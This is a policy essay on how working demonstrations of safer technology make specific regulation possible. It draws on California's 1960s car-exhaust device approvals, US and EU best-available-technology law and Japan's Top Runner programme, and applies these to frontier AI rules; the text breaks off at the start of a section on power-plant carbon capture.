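# How demonstrated technical alternatives make specific AI regulation possible

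## The claim and the kinds of rule it concerns

Governments regulate artificial intelligence through statutes, agency rules and technical standards, and must decide how specific to make each one. They can impose a principle, a general duty such as "take reasonable care" that leaves the means to the regulated company. Or they can impose a mandate, a binding duty specific enough that an outsider can check whether the company has met it. A principle is easier to write when nobody is sure what the right conduct looks like, but that uncertainty also makes it harder to enforce.

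One possible reason regulators settle for principles is that few officials want to order a company to do something that may prove impossible or ruinously expensive. If that is what holds them back, a technical alternative could change their minds. This is a method, device or practice that does the same job as the current one with less harm. It would need a feasibility demonstration, a working example with measured performance and cost, to show that companies can use it in practice. California's law on car exhaust in the 1960s made control devices compulsory only after the state had approved ones that worked. For AI, many of the demonstrations would have to come from alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend.

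### Four premises and two rival explanations

The reasoning is a chain of four premises, and it breaks if any one of them is false.

1. The regulator holds back because it doubts that companies can meet a stricter duty at a tolerable cost.
2. A working example with a known cost removes that doubt.
3. Somebody can write the example down as a duty that an outsider can check.
4. The people with the authority to impose the duty then do so.

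Each of these assumptions can fail. A regulator may hold back because it does not understand the risk, or because the industry has influence in the legislature, and proof of feasibility removes neither obstacle. An example may work on a small model in a laboratory without showing whether it would work on a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Some good practices are easy to recognise but very hard to put into legal language. And a legislature can still fail to act when it has an option that is proven, cheap and checkable.

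"Cost" also covers more than money. A safer method may take extra computing power, delay a release or make the model less capable, and AI researchers often call these drawbacks, taken together, the alignment tax. Cost includes side effects too, such as the loss of privacy when a safeguard works by reading everyone's messages.

Two other explanations fit many of the same histories. In the first, called technology-forcing, the law produces the working example. A government sets a standard that no technology in use can meet, and industry develops the technology because it has to. In the second, political demand produces both the technology and the law. After a disaster the public wants something done, companies that expect a rule invest in safer methods and demonstrate them, and the legislature passes a rule that it would have passed without the demonstration.

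Dates help test for technology-forcing, since a working example either existed when the legislature acted or did not. Political demand is harder to rule out. The most informative cases are those where places faced similar public pressure but only one had a working example, or where a good device went unused for years until the pressure arrived. The explanations can also overlap, since a government that intends to regulate can fund the research that makes regulation feasible. So the useful question is how much a demonstration adds when some demand already exists.

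### Four kinds of rule

A demonstration has to prove different things depending on the kind of rule a regulator has in mind. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a study of how specific the rules for frontier AI should be, mentions possible AI requirements of all four kinds.

| Kind of rule | What the rule fixes | AI example | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|---|
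| Principle | A general aim | Frontier AI systems should be "safe and secure" | Whether the company's conduct fits the aim, case by case |
| Performance standard | A measured result, with the method left open | A model must reach a set level of robustness to jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safeguards) | The model's result on an agreed test |
| Design standard | A particular method or device | Developers must fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the training | Whether the developer used the method |
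| Management-based rule | Planning and documentation | Developers must keep a policy that ties dangerous capabilities to safeguards | Whether the policy exists and the records show that staff followed it |

A design standard depends most on a demonstration, because the legislator has to know that the required method works, and works for more than one company. A performance standard needs evidence that somebody has reached the required level. It also needs a test method, a repeatable procedure for measuring whether a model meets the standard. A management-based rule depends far less on demonstrations, because a company can write a plan for handling dangerous capabilities before anyone knows how to measure them well. However, an inspector who finds the paperwork in order may still not know whether the model is safe. The claim about demonstrations therefore mostly concerns performance and design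 standards.

Schuett and colleagues divide the field more coarsely, into rules and principles at two ends of a spectrum. They use driving as an example. With a limit of 70 miles per hour, drivers know in advance what they may do, and the police can check their speed with a device. If the duty is to drive "at a reasonable speed", the two sides are left to argue afterwards about what was reasonable. They place performance-based and management-based regulation towards the principles end, but note that some scholars think the labels differ in substance. That difference matters here because a required jailbreak score leaves the method open, as a principle does, but an outsider with the right test can check it almost as mechanically as a car's speed.

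### The case for starting with principles

Some argue that strict rules for frontier AI would be premature, which challenges the view that demonstrations can make stricter rules possible. Schuett and colleagues advise policymakers to start by mandating high-level principles, to have regulators and independent third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and to urgently build up regulators' expertise. They expect regulation to become more rule-based as best practices emerge.

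They reach this advice by asking two sets of questions about each requirement. The first set determines the most specific form the requirement should take. It covers how well experts understand the risk, whether it is clear what conduct would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far companies' incentives already favor the right conduct. To judge whether the conduct is clear, they want policymakers to consider whether best practices exist, how complex and context-dependent the conduct is, and how quickly the idea of responsible conduct is changing.

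The second set of considerations determines whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should write the detail. These are expertise, the burden of keeping the text up to date, the incentives of whoever writes it, and whether each body can supervise the one below it. Even detail written by a standards body, the lowest of the three, can carry legal weight. In the European Union, a company that follows a standard from an officially appointed standards body is presumed to comply with the law that the standard supports.

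Schuett and colleagues then apply these questions to nine safety practices that the British government listed before its 2023 AI summit. They judge that rules for several of them should stay abstract for now, including evaluations for dangerous capabilities, measures against misuse, and controls on training data. Requirements to report information about models can already be quite specific, partly because developers widely publish model cards (short standard descriptions of a model) and partly because companies have commercial reasons to say too little. Rules for reporting ordinary software flaws can also be specific, because established bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, have norms that can be copied. Rules for labelling AI-generated material can be specific too, because neighbouring fields have standards, although current watermarks do not reliably survive tampering.

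These scholars are generally willing to write a practice into a rule when somebody already has it working, and unwilling when nobody does. This pattern favours the claim, but it reflects their judgement about what regulators should do and does not show what regulators actually do.

Their advice rests on seven stated assumptions:

- The risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
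- Many safety practices are still nascent.
- Frontier developers are best placed to invent better practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
- Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

A good demonstration most directly weakens the assumption that safety practices are nascent, by which Schuett and colleagues mean that it is often unclear what specific behaviour would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A measured, repeatable example can make this clear. If the researchers publish enough detail, the example also narrows the regulator's information gap and makes a detailed rule easier to draft. If they work at a university or an independent institute, it weakens the assumption that frontier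 developers are best placed to innovate. It hardly affects the remaining assumptions, because a safer training method does not show which dangers the next model will bring, fix a developer's incentives, or change how much legal uncertainty a rich company can tolerate.

Schuett and colleagues accept most of this. They write that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if adequate safety measures exist and policymakers can turn them into requirements, if others can innovate on safety about as well as the developers, and if legal certainty is a key aim. In 2024, when GPT-4 and Claude 3 were at the frontier, they did not think those conditions held in general.

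Their reasoning does not quite match the first premise, however. They warn that over-specific rules can burden companies needlessly and curtail good uses of the technology, but none of their questions is simply whether companies can afford the safer practice. Their main worry is that nobody knows which conduct reduces the risk. To address that worry, a demonstration has to show that the method reduces the harm, and by how much, before its price is worth discussing.

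Specific rules can also fail after everyone has agreed on them. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants but started moving towards principles in the 1990s, because the requirements had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island and had come to seem too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues add that the comparison with AI is imperfect, since nuclear technology came out of the military and the early regulators knew more about it than industry did. They also warn that companies learn to game exact rules, and cite Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal. AI regulators start with less knowledge than the nuclear regulators had, so they are more likely to require the wrong things.

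### Measurement and falling cost

A technology can make rules possible even if it is not itself a safer method. In a broader version of the argument, technology drives governance by making conduct measurable and by making good conduct easy.

The chassis dynamometer is an example of measurement. It is a set of rollers that simulates road resistance while a car runs in place, so that testers can repeat a fuel-efficiency measurement and get the comparable figures on which American fuel economy standards depend. More recently, infrared imaging, including imaging from satellites, has allowed observers to trace large leaks of methane, an invisible gas, to particular oil and gas sites. This gave operators a reason to fix the leaks, and the European Union went on to set methane requirements for imported fossil fuels. Both technologies give outsiders a way to check, as the third premise requires,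 though neither makes anything cleaner by itself.

A demonstration that leads to lower costs can make a rule possible, but it can also make one unnecessary. Subsidised milk depots first proved that there was a market for pasteurised milk. Commercial investment then brought the price down, and pasteurisation later became mandatory. That sequence is close to the one in the four premises. With wind and solar power, costs fell as manufacturers produced more, until clean electricity could compete on price and the case for forcing anyone to buy it became weaker. Demonstrations should therefore matter most for law when the safer method is cheap enough for a regulator to require but still expensive enough that companies will not adopt it on their own.

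For AI, the argument is that a lack of political will is only part of what holds regulation back. Voters and policymakers have some appetite for regulation, but they lack reproducible tests, cheap ways to evaluate AI agents, and well-specified options to choose from. Without a shared test suite, a developer required to evaluate its model largely decides how to do so. Companies' fear of exposing trade secrets also hinders outside audits, though tools for confidential auditing could help.

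The historical cases are weaker evidence about causes than they look, because all of them are successes and some involved clear political demand. Congress enacted the fuel economy standards in 1975, two years after the Arab oil embargo began. The dynamometer made those standards workable, but saying it caused them would overstate its role.

### Feasibility as a condition for survival

Feasibility matters in John Kingdon's theory of how proposals become policy, which is well known in political science. He set it out in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study of American federal policymaking on health and transport. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) explains that, in this theory, policy changes markedly only when three largely separate "streams" meet during a brief window: attention turns to a problem, a worked-out solution is available, and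 policymakers have both the motive and the opportunity to adopt it.

Technical feasibility belongs to the stream of solutions. Experts and officials float proposals, and others criticize and recombine them. This slowly makes the proposals more workable, more acceptable to the values of the people involved, and more predictable in cost. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review of the research since Kingdon, describes a later, more testable version of the theory in which a proposal's success depends on "demonstrated technical feasibility", fit with prevailing norms and an acceptable budgetary cost. A proposal can therefore be technically feasible and still fail because it offends people or because no policy window opens.

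In this theory, attention shifts abruptly from one problem to the next, while solutions take years to mature. The people who promote a solution therefore have to develop it before anyone asks for it, then wait for a problem to attach it to. This timing counts against the idea that political demand produces everything. Cairney and Jones repeat Kingdon's image of these promoters as surfers waiting for a big wave. On that picture, a demonstration cannot create the attention, but without one there may be no solution ready when attention comes.

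The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued, however, that major change sometimes follows a huge surge of attention, and that it can happen quickly when the decision moves to a venue less committed to existing policy. In those cases, the slow working-over of a proposal constrains the outcome less. Kingdon's theory also has less evidence behind it than its fame suggests. Cairney and Jones found that most studies applying it engage only superficially with wider policy theory, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, note complaints that researchers have failed to define and measure its main concepts consistently. The theory is useful for describing what a demonstration might do, but it does not establish how often demonstrations have that effect.

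A proposal that reaches the agenda may still not become law. Signé describes later work that distinguishes between a window for getting a proposal or commitment onto the agenda and another for getting it adopted, where vetoes, party numbers and bargaining decide the outcome. Signé also reports research finding that public attention to AI on social media influenced the agenda of the US Congress when the discussion was about economic effects. Discussion of AI ethics had no such influence, even though policymakers were paying more attention to ethics.

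## Approval of a device as the trigger for a law: California exhaust controls

California's requirement to control car exhaust took effect in the 1960s because outside suppliers had convinced a state board that exhaust could be controlled. Los Angeles had suffered severe smog since 1943. In 1950 Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, linked the smog to hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) and nitrogen oxides, which react in sunlight, and identified the county's cars and trucks as a source of the hydrocarbons. In October 1953 Kenneth Hahn, an elected county supervisor, asked the county's lawyer, Harold Kennedy, whether the county could require control devices on cars sold there. According to *Before the Muskie Act*, a sourced timeline on the car-history website Ate Up With Motor, Kennedy replied that such a rule would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" until a "satisfactory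 device is perfected and available on the market".

Kennedy's opinion is unusually direct evidence that doubts about feasibility hold regulators back. It also left the carmakers in a comfortable position, because everyone expected them to perfect the device. Hahn spent years writing to ask them when it would be ready. In April 1958 a General Motors vice-president answered that the company's experimental devices were not yet "commercially acceptable" and that "the solution cannot be ordered by legislation". A Chrysler engineer wrote in the same month that nobody could yet set a realistic deadline.

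### A duty that waited for two devices

In 1959 the legislature told the state health department to set limits on exhaust emissions. The department chose 275 parts per million of hydrocarbons and 1.5 percent carbon monoxide. It estimated that a car without controls emitted 1,375 parts per million and 3.8 percent, so the limits required cuts of about 80 percent for hydrocarbons and 60 percent for carbon monoxide. It set no limit for nitrogen oxides because it thought it had too little data, and this omission caused problems later.

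The limits got their legal force from the Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Act, which Governor Pat Brown signed in April 1960. The Act created a board to certify devices that met the limits. One year after the board had certified at least two devices, most new cars sold in California would be required to have one. Used cars would follow on a slower timetable, except in counties that opted out. The board could exempt types of vehicle for which no device was available.

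With only one certified device, the state would have forced every buyer to use a single supplier. In its *Report to Governor Edmund G. Brown and the Legislature* (1961), the California Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board said it hoped to certify more than two, since competition would improve the devices and lower prices. The board also thought redesigned engines would be the ideal solution, but that the smog was too urgent to wait for them.

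The legislature had therefore already decided in 1960 to require exhaust controls, and the requirement would take effect without another vote if two devices passed testing.

### How the board tested a device

A limit of 275 parts per million means little unless the test specifies how to drive the car. An engine emits more while it warms up and releases extra hydrocarbons when the driver lifts off the throttle, so the same car could pass on one route and fail on another. Without an agreed test, the board would have no way to settle a dispute between a supplier that claimed its device met the limit and a carmaker that disagreed.

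The carmakers' own trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, began a survey of Los Angeles traffic in 1956 and used it to design a driving cycle of 11 steps. Engineers then measured the exhaust of 293 cars, most of them on a version of that cycle, and the health department later based its estimate for uncontrolled cars on the results. In May 1961 the board approved a test that ran the cycle on a chassis dynamometer instead of a test track. The test began with a shorter cycle of seven steps, repeated six times to capture the warm-up. From January 1964 the board used a seven-step cycle alone.

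Passing the emissions test was the first stage. The Act also required the board to consider what a device cost to buy and install, how long it lasted, and how easily somebody could check that it was working. The board added criteria for noise, heat, smell, safety and the effect on the engine. It planned to test 25 units of each device, taking measurements at intervals up to 20,000 miles. It would not develop anything itself, and tested only to confirm data that suppliers had submitted.

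Cost was the hardest criterion to define. The board doubted that it could name one reasonable price, because a device that lasted five years might justify a price too high for one that lasted a year. It started collecting prices and lifetimes for mufflers, batteries and car heaters for comparison. For the simpler devices that control fumes from the crankcase (the lower part of the engine), it decided that the price must not be an undue burden on the motorist. The California Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board's *Resolutions Index* includes a staff report on a Volkswagen kit of this kind, which passed with an estimated installed cost of $7 to $9.

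### What the carmakers agreed among themselves

Much of what is known about the carmakers' side comes from a memorandum in which lawyers at the US Justice Department recommended criminal charges. A court sealed the evidence behind it in 1969. Phillip Burton, a congressman from California, obtained a copy and published it in the Congressional Record (1971). Prosecutors chose the quotations in it, and the companies never had to answer them at a trial. But the quotations are the companies' own words from the time, and they are consistent with what the companies did in public.

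The carmakers had agreed in 1955 to share patents on emission controls without royalties. In January 1958, the trade association's engineering committee endorsed "a single announcement and uniform adoption date" for any device, so that no company could gain publicity at the others' expense, according to Ate Up With Motor's account of the memorandum. Chrysler and General Motors thought that Ford had just gained such publicity by promoting its work on catalysts.

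In November 1959 the association announced that new cars in California would soon have crankcase controls, at about $10 each. An American Motors research director wrote privately that the timing was meant to "possibly slow down any regulatory action on this matter". The devices worked, and the carmakers extended them to the whole country for 1963 after a federal official threatened legislation. But during the 1964 model year Ford removed them from most of its cars, keeping them on those bound for states that required them.

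The agreement on exhaust came under strain because Chrysler found a cheap solution. In March 1962 its engineers concluded that they could meet California's limits with a leaner fuel mixture and changes to the ignition timing, which they named the Cleaner Air Package. The package needed careful tune-ups but no converter or air pump. Chrysler lent prototypes to Los Angeles County, and in May the association's committee discussed "the problems that had arisen" as a result. When Chrysler announced in November that it would try the package on production cars, the other members criticised it harshly in private. By early 1964 the county was saying that it would buy Chryslers for its fleet only if they had the package. Ford's president complained that "Chrysler is playing us as suckers".

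Chrysler's rivals also had earlier work to build on. Engineers from Ford and General Motors had described their own systems at a conference in March 1962. These pumped fresh air into the hot exhaust to burn the leftover fuel and carbon monoxide.

On 17 January 1964, the association's engineering committee resolved that members should "adopt the goal" of delaying compliance until the 1967 models. The committee knew that the board would probably soon approve two devices. A memorandum in March gave the objective as "holding the line". It proposed that if the board approved two catalytic converters, the companies would probably have to say there was not enough engineering time to fit them to 1966 cars. The day after the memorandum, the association publicly announced 1967 as its target.

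### June 1964 and the 1966 models

On 17 June 1964 the board approved four exhaust devices, all from partnerships of outside suppliers. Three were catalytic converters, which use a catalyst to oxidise the pollutants, and one was an afterburner, which burns them in a flame. In July, Commercial Motor's *Exhaust-purifiers to be Compulsory in California* reported that the manufacturers estimated the devices would cost £18 to £43 installed, roughly $50 to $120 at the exchange rate of the time.

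The approvals started the one-year period, which would end in June 1965, just in time to cover the 1966 models. The carmakers had planned to plead a lack of time. Instead, on 12 August, eight weeks after the approvals, the four largest told the board that most of their 1966 cars for California would comply, and the board passed resolutions congratulating them.

The board's resolutions record when each developer applied and when it won approval:

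| Developer | Method | Applied | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arvin and Universal Oil Products | Catalytic converter | February 1961 | June 1964 |
| American Machine and Foundry, and Chromalloy | Afterburner | March 1961 | June 1964 |
| W. R. Grace and Norris Thermador | Catalytic converter | May 1961 | June 1964 |
| Walker and American Cyanamid | Catalytic converter | September 1961 | June 1964 |
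| Chrysler | Engine adjustments | July 1963 | November 1964 |
| Ford | Air injection | September 1964 | July 1965 |
| General Motors | Air injection | October 1964 | July 1965 |
| American Motors | Air injection | October 1964 | July 1965 |

Ford and General Motors had been describing air injection to fellow engineers for more than two years, but they applied for approval only after the outsiders had received it. This suggests that technology was not what held them back. They may have needed some of those years to turn the work they reported at conferences into systems reliable enough for production. Even so, all of them had an approved system within 13 months of the outsiders' approval.

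The carmakers later reprinted many of the board's documents in the *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971), which they filed with the US Supreme Court when several states sued them. They chose which documents to include, and had an interest in making the outsiders' devices look bad. One document is a staff report on the afterburner, written a week before its approval. The staff found that the device met the emission limits, but that the applicants had not supplied a final warranty, a firm price, servicing plans beyond the first year or enough data on its life beyond 12,000 miles. They still recommended approval, on condition of monthly progress reports, and noted that the board would be relying heavily on the applicant and the carmaker to scale up production and fix small faults.

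So the board acted on a demonstration that its own staff considered incomplete. It could also grant exemptions, and in January 1965 it exempted about 2 percent of expected sales of American-made 1966 vehicles because it found no practical way to control those models.

### What happened to the suppliers

The four partnerships had spent about $20 million on their devices, according to Time's *Autos*. No carmaker ever fitted one to a new car. Carmakers preferred their own systems, or designs they could take from one another for free under the 1955 agreement.

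Used cars were the other possible market. In 1965 the legislature capped the price of an exhaust device for a used car at $65, including installation. The afterburner was the only one of the four devices approved for used cars, and Louis Fuller, the air pollution officer for Los Angeles County, told legislators in March 1966 that he thought it cost $85 to $90. Fuller believed Norris Thermador could sell a device for $65, but said the company was reluctant to invest millions in production. The law still required two approved devices before anyone had to buy one, and the legislature might change the rules again. The two-device condition, which had protected buyers of new cars from a monopoly, meant that a supplier of used-car devices had no market until a competitor's device was also approved.

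The legislature also declined to require servicing, although every approved system depended on regular maintenance. In September 1965 the board restricted the certificates it had issued before 13 July. The outsiders' new-car devices would count only if the state made servicing compulsory, and Chrysler's package would count only for 1966 models. The restrictions did not apply to the air-injection systems because the board had approved them on 14 July.

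In 1967 the state health department reported that the carmakers' rejection of independent technology had "removed much of the stimulus for further device development". The independent suppliers had made the rule possible but earned almost nothing from it, so other suppliers had little reason to attempt the next improvement.

### How the devices performed on the road

In November 1966, Los Angeles County reported that more than half of 532 cars tested from the 1966 model year exceeded the limit for hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide or both. Failures became more common with mileage, and the county predicted that practically every car would fail by 50,000 miles. Hahn, who had asked for devices since 1953, said motorists had paid $47 million for "potential junk". The carmakers blamed poor maintenance, while the board said the cars came close to the limits on average and were still much cleaner than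 older ones.

The controls also increased emissions of nitrogen oxides, by about 10 percent according to the board's director. Burning fuel more completely reduces hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide but tends to make nitrogen oxides harder to control. The health department had set no limit for nitrogen oxides in 1959, so the board had no standard under which to reject a device that increased them. Fuller warned that the increase might cancel out what the controls achieved against smog.

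Despite both failures, the suppliers had demonstrated what the board required, which was low emissions of two pollutants from a well-maintained car over a limited distance. The fault was in the rule, whose test did not match ordinary driving, and California worked to fix it. The state adopted a limit for nitrogen oxides in 1965, effective with the 1971 models, and from 1969 regulators stopped letting clean cars offset dirty ones during certification. Still, the health department estimated in 1967 that hydrocarbon emissions in the big cities would fall only to their 1957 level by 1970. The original goal had been the 1940 level, but the number of cars kept growing.

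### The antitrust case

Los Angeles County asked the US attorney general in January 1965 to investigate whether the carmakers had conspired over smog controls. A federal grand jury began work in July 1966 and reported in October 1967. In January 1969 the Justice Department brought a civil suit against the carmakers' trade association and its members, although the department's own lawyers had recommended criminal charges. Pop History Dig, a popular history website, summarises the allegation as a sixteen-year conspiracy to prevent and delay pollution controls.

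In September 1969 the department ended the case before trial by accepting a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. The decree ended the patent agreement and barred the companies from exchanging emissions technology or coordinating their announcements, but they admitted nothing. California's attorney general and officials from cities around the country objected. The judge approved the settlement within weeks and sealed the grand jury's records. Burton complained in the Congressional Record that the settlement provided no compensation, made later lawsuits harder and did not forbid the companies to destroy old documents.

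Without a judgment, the conspiracy is not proven in law. Whether or not the companies conspired, the association had publicly announced its 1967 target and the companies then complied for 1966, which is the fact that matters most for this history.

### How much the demonstration explains

The approvals' visible effect was therefore to bring exhaust controls forward by about one model year. That may understate their importance, since the carmakers already expected the board to approve somebody's device when they set the 1967 target. Without outside suppliers, only the carmakers could have supplied the two devices the Act required, and they had an understanding that none of them would move first. Chrysler might have moved first anyway, but its package would have counted as only one device.

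The wording of the Act mattered as much as the devices. In 1953, Kennedy had wanted a device "available on the market". The four devices of 1964 would arguably have failed that test, because no carmaker was selling them and none ever did. The 1960 Act required only certification, so a supplier that made no cars could show that the limits were achievable, and the legislature had already decided what would happen next. Without that commitment, the same four devices might have led only to another hearing.

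The Act also helped to produce the demonstrations. All four partnerships applied after it passed, and Time describes them as rushing to capture a potentially huge market. The Act was therefore partly technology-forcing, but it was gentler than the Clean Air Act of 1970. California set limits but did not require anyone to meet them until someone had demonstrated how, whereas Congress set limits and deadlines without waiting for a device.

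It is much harder to separate the effect of public demand from that of the devices. By 1960 smog affected 25 of California's 58 counties and cost farmers about $8 million a year in ruined crops, which won the programme support from both parties. A state with cleaner air might never have passed the Act, however good the devices were. One case is not enough to tell how often demonstrating a device would lead to a law where public demand was weaker.

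Used cars offer a rough comparison within the same state. The smog and the legislature were the same, but in March 1966 no exhaust device met the $65 price limit and no requirement to install one had taken effect. This suggests that demand for controls was not enough on its own, though demand was also weaker for used cars. In December 1964 the state had sent car owners a confusing form about crankcase devices, to be completed under penalty of perjury, and the backlash had already persuaded the governor and legislators to scale back the requirements for used cars. The price limit also shows how little they were willing to ask of people who already owned a car.

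## What the law accepts as demonstrated technology

In 1970 Congress adopted a looser test than Harold Kennedy's, which called for a device already on the market. Section 111 of the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set emission limits for new factories and power plants at the level they can achieve with the "best system of emission reduction" that the agency finds "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account.

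Under a best available technology (BAT) standard, the agency picks a technology, works out what it can do, and sets a limit based on that, usually a performance standard. How much proof the agency needs depends on a few words in the statute, which courts have been interpreting for fifty years.

### Available, demonstrated, achievable, feasible

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most challenges to national air rules, defined two of the law's terms in *Essex Chem. Corp. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a case about sulphuric acid plants and coal-fired boilers. A control system is "adequately demonstrated" if it is reasonably reliable and reasonably efficient, without exorbitant financial cost or environmental harm. A standard is "achievable" if it lies within what that system can do. The standard cannot be purely theoretical or experimental, but plants need not already be meeting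 it routinely.

The court separately examines whether a technology works in practice and whether it can meet the numerical limit. A dust filter, for example, may have worked in cement plants for years and still be unable to meet a limit close to zero.

The European Union's Industrial Emissions Directive counts a technique as "available" if it has reached a scale that lets the industry use it under economically and technically viable conditions. The operator must be able to obtain it, but it need not be in use in the operator's own country. The EPA (2025) summarised the US case law on new plants in its proposal to repeal the carbon limits described below. Under that case law, a technology need not be available yet if the agency can reasonably project that it will be when the plant is built.

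The workplace safety law of 1970 requires limits on toxic substances that protect workers "to the extent feasible". In 1981 the Supreme Court read "feasible" to mean "capable of being done", and held that the agency need not weigh costs against benefits. A year earlier, in a case about lead, the D.C. Circuit had required a reasonable possibility that a typical firm could develop and install controls that would meet the limit in most of its operations. The limit may force some firms to close, but the industry as a whole must survive. Because the controls may still be in development, this test can require less demonstration than section 111 does.

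### How far a regulator may extrapolate

EPA's first limits under section 111 covered dust from new cement plants. The manufacturers sued, and Judge Harold Leventhal listed their complaints: EPA had skipped an environmental review, neglected costs, treated cement more harshly than power plants and incinerators, and failed to show that plants could meet the limits.

In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit held that a technology need not be in routine use anywhere to count as demonstrated. Section 111 applies to plants not yet built, so EPA may consider what it can fairly project for them. It is not confined to the present "state of the art", a phrase that recurs in AI rules. But the projection must be reasonable, and the court ruled out a "crystal ball" inquiry. The court also allowed more room for prediction when a deadline is years away than when limits apply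 immediately, as the cement limits did. It took part of this reasoning from *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*, a car emissions case decided earlier that year.

The court still sent EPA's limits back at first. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (ELR) summary, *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the agency had given manufacturers its test results and methods too late for them to comment, and had answered technical criticisms inadequately. The court upheld the limits in 1975, after EPA had dealt with the criticisms, according to ELR's *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Train* (1975). A regulator can therefore make little use of a demonstration if the companies that must comply cannot examine it.

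Later cases set limits on extrapolation. In *National Lime Association v. EPA* (1980), the D.C. Circuit reviewed dust standards for lime kilns. The control technology was plainly demonstrated, since 24 percent of the kilns surveyed used fabric filters and 31 percent used high-energy scrubbers, which wash the gas. But the court sent these standards back too, because EPA had not established that plants could meet them. It had tested only a few plants and had not shown that they represented the industry, with its different kilns, fuels and types of limestone.

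Regulators may also use evidence from other industries. In *Lignite Energy Council v. EPA* (1999), the same court let the agency set a limit on nitrogen oxides for industrial boilers using results from power-station boilers. It held that the agency could not rely on speculation but could use reasonable extrapolation to make up for a shortage of data. In the 1970s, courts applying water law let a regulator apply one industry's technology to another only after finding that the technology existed elsewhere, was transferable, and was likely to produce the required reduction in its new setting.

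Results from a pilot plant may not hold at full size. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit allowed EPA to count on improvements in design and operation that plants had not yet made, if substantial evidence showed that the improvements were feasible and would deliver the required performance. By that reasoning, a pilot can support a standard when the agency can explain why the pilot's results should hold at full size.

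### When cost rules a technology out

Section 111 requires EPA to consider cost but gives no formula. In the cement case, the agency estimated that controls would make up about 12 percent of the investment in a new plant, and that producers could pass the expense on to customers. The court accepted this without requiring a full comparison of costs and benefits in dollars. When the case returned in 1975, the court asked whether the costs exceeded what the industry could "bear and survive".

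That is a lenient test for a regulator that wants to act. EPA notes that the court in *Costle* gave it broad discretion to weigh the cost of controls against the emissions they prevent, their energy use and their other environmental effects. That discretion can also help a regulator that does not want to act, because a court that defers when EPA finds a cost reasonable may also defer when EPA, under a later administration, finds a similar cost unreasonable, provided the agency explains the change.

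### How regulators build a BAT standard

The US Clean Water Act of 1972 divides the idea into tiers, with a different benchmark and a different treatment of cost in each.

| Tier | Applies to | Benchmark | Role of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practicable technology | Existing plants, as a first step | Average of the best plants in the industry | EPA compares total cost with the benefits |
| Best conventional technology | Existing plants, for ordinary pollutants such as suspended solids | Controls beyond the first step | The extra cost must pass tests of reasonableness, including a comparison with public sewage works |
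| Best available technology economically achievable | Existing plants, mainly for toxic pollutants | The best-performing plant, or technology from another industry | EPA considers cost, and the industry must be able to afford it |
| New source standards | New plants | Best available demonstrated technology | EPA considers cost, but builders can design the controls in from the start |

Setting one of these standards mostly involves collecting data from plants. The Federal Register's *Supplemental Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards for the Steam Electric Power Generating* (2024) shows that EPA gathered information from utilities, equipment vendors and engineering firms for its 2024 limits on wastewater from coal-fired power stations. EPA then compared several control options, divided the industry into subcategories and estimated costs plant by plant. It also checked the effects on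 electricity prices and on pollution other than water pollution.

The European Union has companies, governments and environmental groups do much of this work together. A bureau in Seville, part of the European Commission's research service, convenes a working group for each industry. The group agrees on what to measure, and plants fill in questionnaires about their techniques, emissions and operating conditions. The bureau drafts a reference document from the answers, and members argue over successive drafts. National governments then vote on the document's central chapter, the "BAT conclusions", which the Commission adopts as law.

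The conclusions give a range of emissions for each pollutant. For large existing plants that burn pulverised coal, for example, the range for nitrogen oxides is 65 to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, averaged over a year. National authorities must write permits that keep emissions within the range in normal operation, and must update existing permits to match within four years. They can grant an exception where local conditions or a plant's technical characteristics would make the cost disproportionate to the benefit.

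This procedure gives the regulator some of the information it lacks, because the industry supplies performance data that its rivals and critics can challenge. However, the companies know their plants better than anyone else involved, and they benefit if the top of the range is lenient. For years, authorities could simply write the top of the range into a permit. A 2024 revision of the directive required them to set the strictest limit within the range that the plant can achieve.

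### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan's Top Runner programme bases energy-efficiency standards directly on products already on sale. It began in 1999 with products such as cars, air conditioners and televisions. In each category, the government finds the most efficient model on the market and adjusts its efficiency for expected technical progress to set a target that every manufacturer must meet about three to ten years later. A company complies if the average efficiency of the products it sells, weighted by sales volume, reaches the target, so it can keep an inefficient model on the market by selling enough efficient ones.

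A product that customers already buy leaves less doubt than a pilot plant about whether the technology exists and what it costs. Officials still have to judge which products to include in the comparison. When they set car targets for 2015, they left out hybrids because a small, expensive part of the market would otherwise have set the standard for everyone.

The trade ministry reported that air conditioners became about 68 percent more efficient between 1997 and 2004, against an expected 66 percent, and that refrigerators improved by 55 percent between 1998 and 2004, against an expected 31 percent. These figures do not separate the programme's effect from improvements that manufacturers would have made anyway, and the wide margin for refrigerators may mean that their target was too easy. Sanctions are mild, ranging from advice to public naming to a small fine. Still, the programme repeatedly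 used the measured performance of real products to set binding targets for a wide range of goods.

### A hard case: capturing 90 percent of a power plant's carbon

Governments based standards on cement filters and air conditioners that were already in commercial use. But in 2024, EPA based its Carbon Pollution Standards on carbon capture at power stations, which was not in general use. In the usual process, a liquid solvent absorbs carbon dioxide from the flue gas, heating the solvent releases the carbon dioxide, and compressors send it through a pipeline to underground storage.

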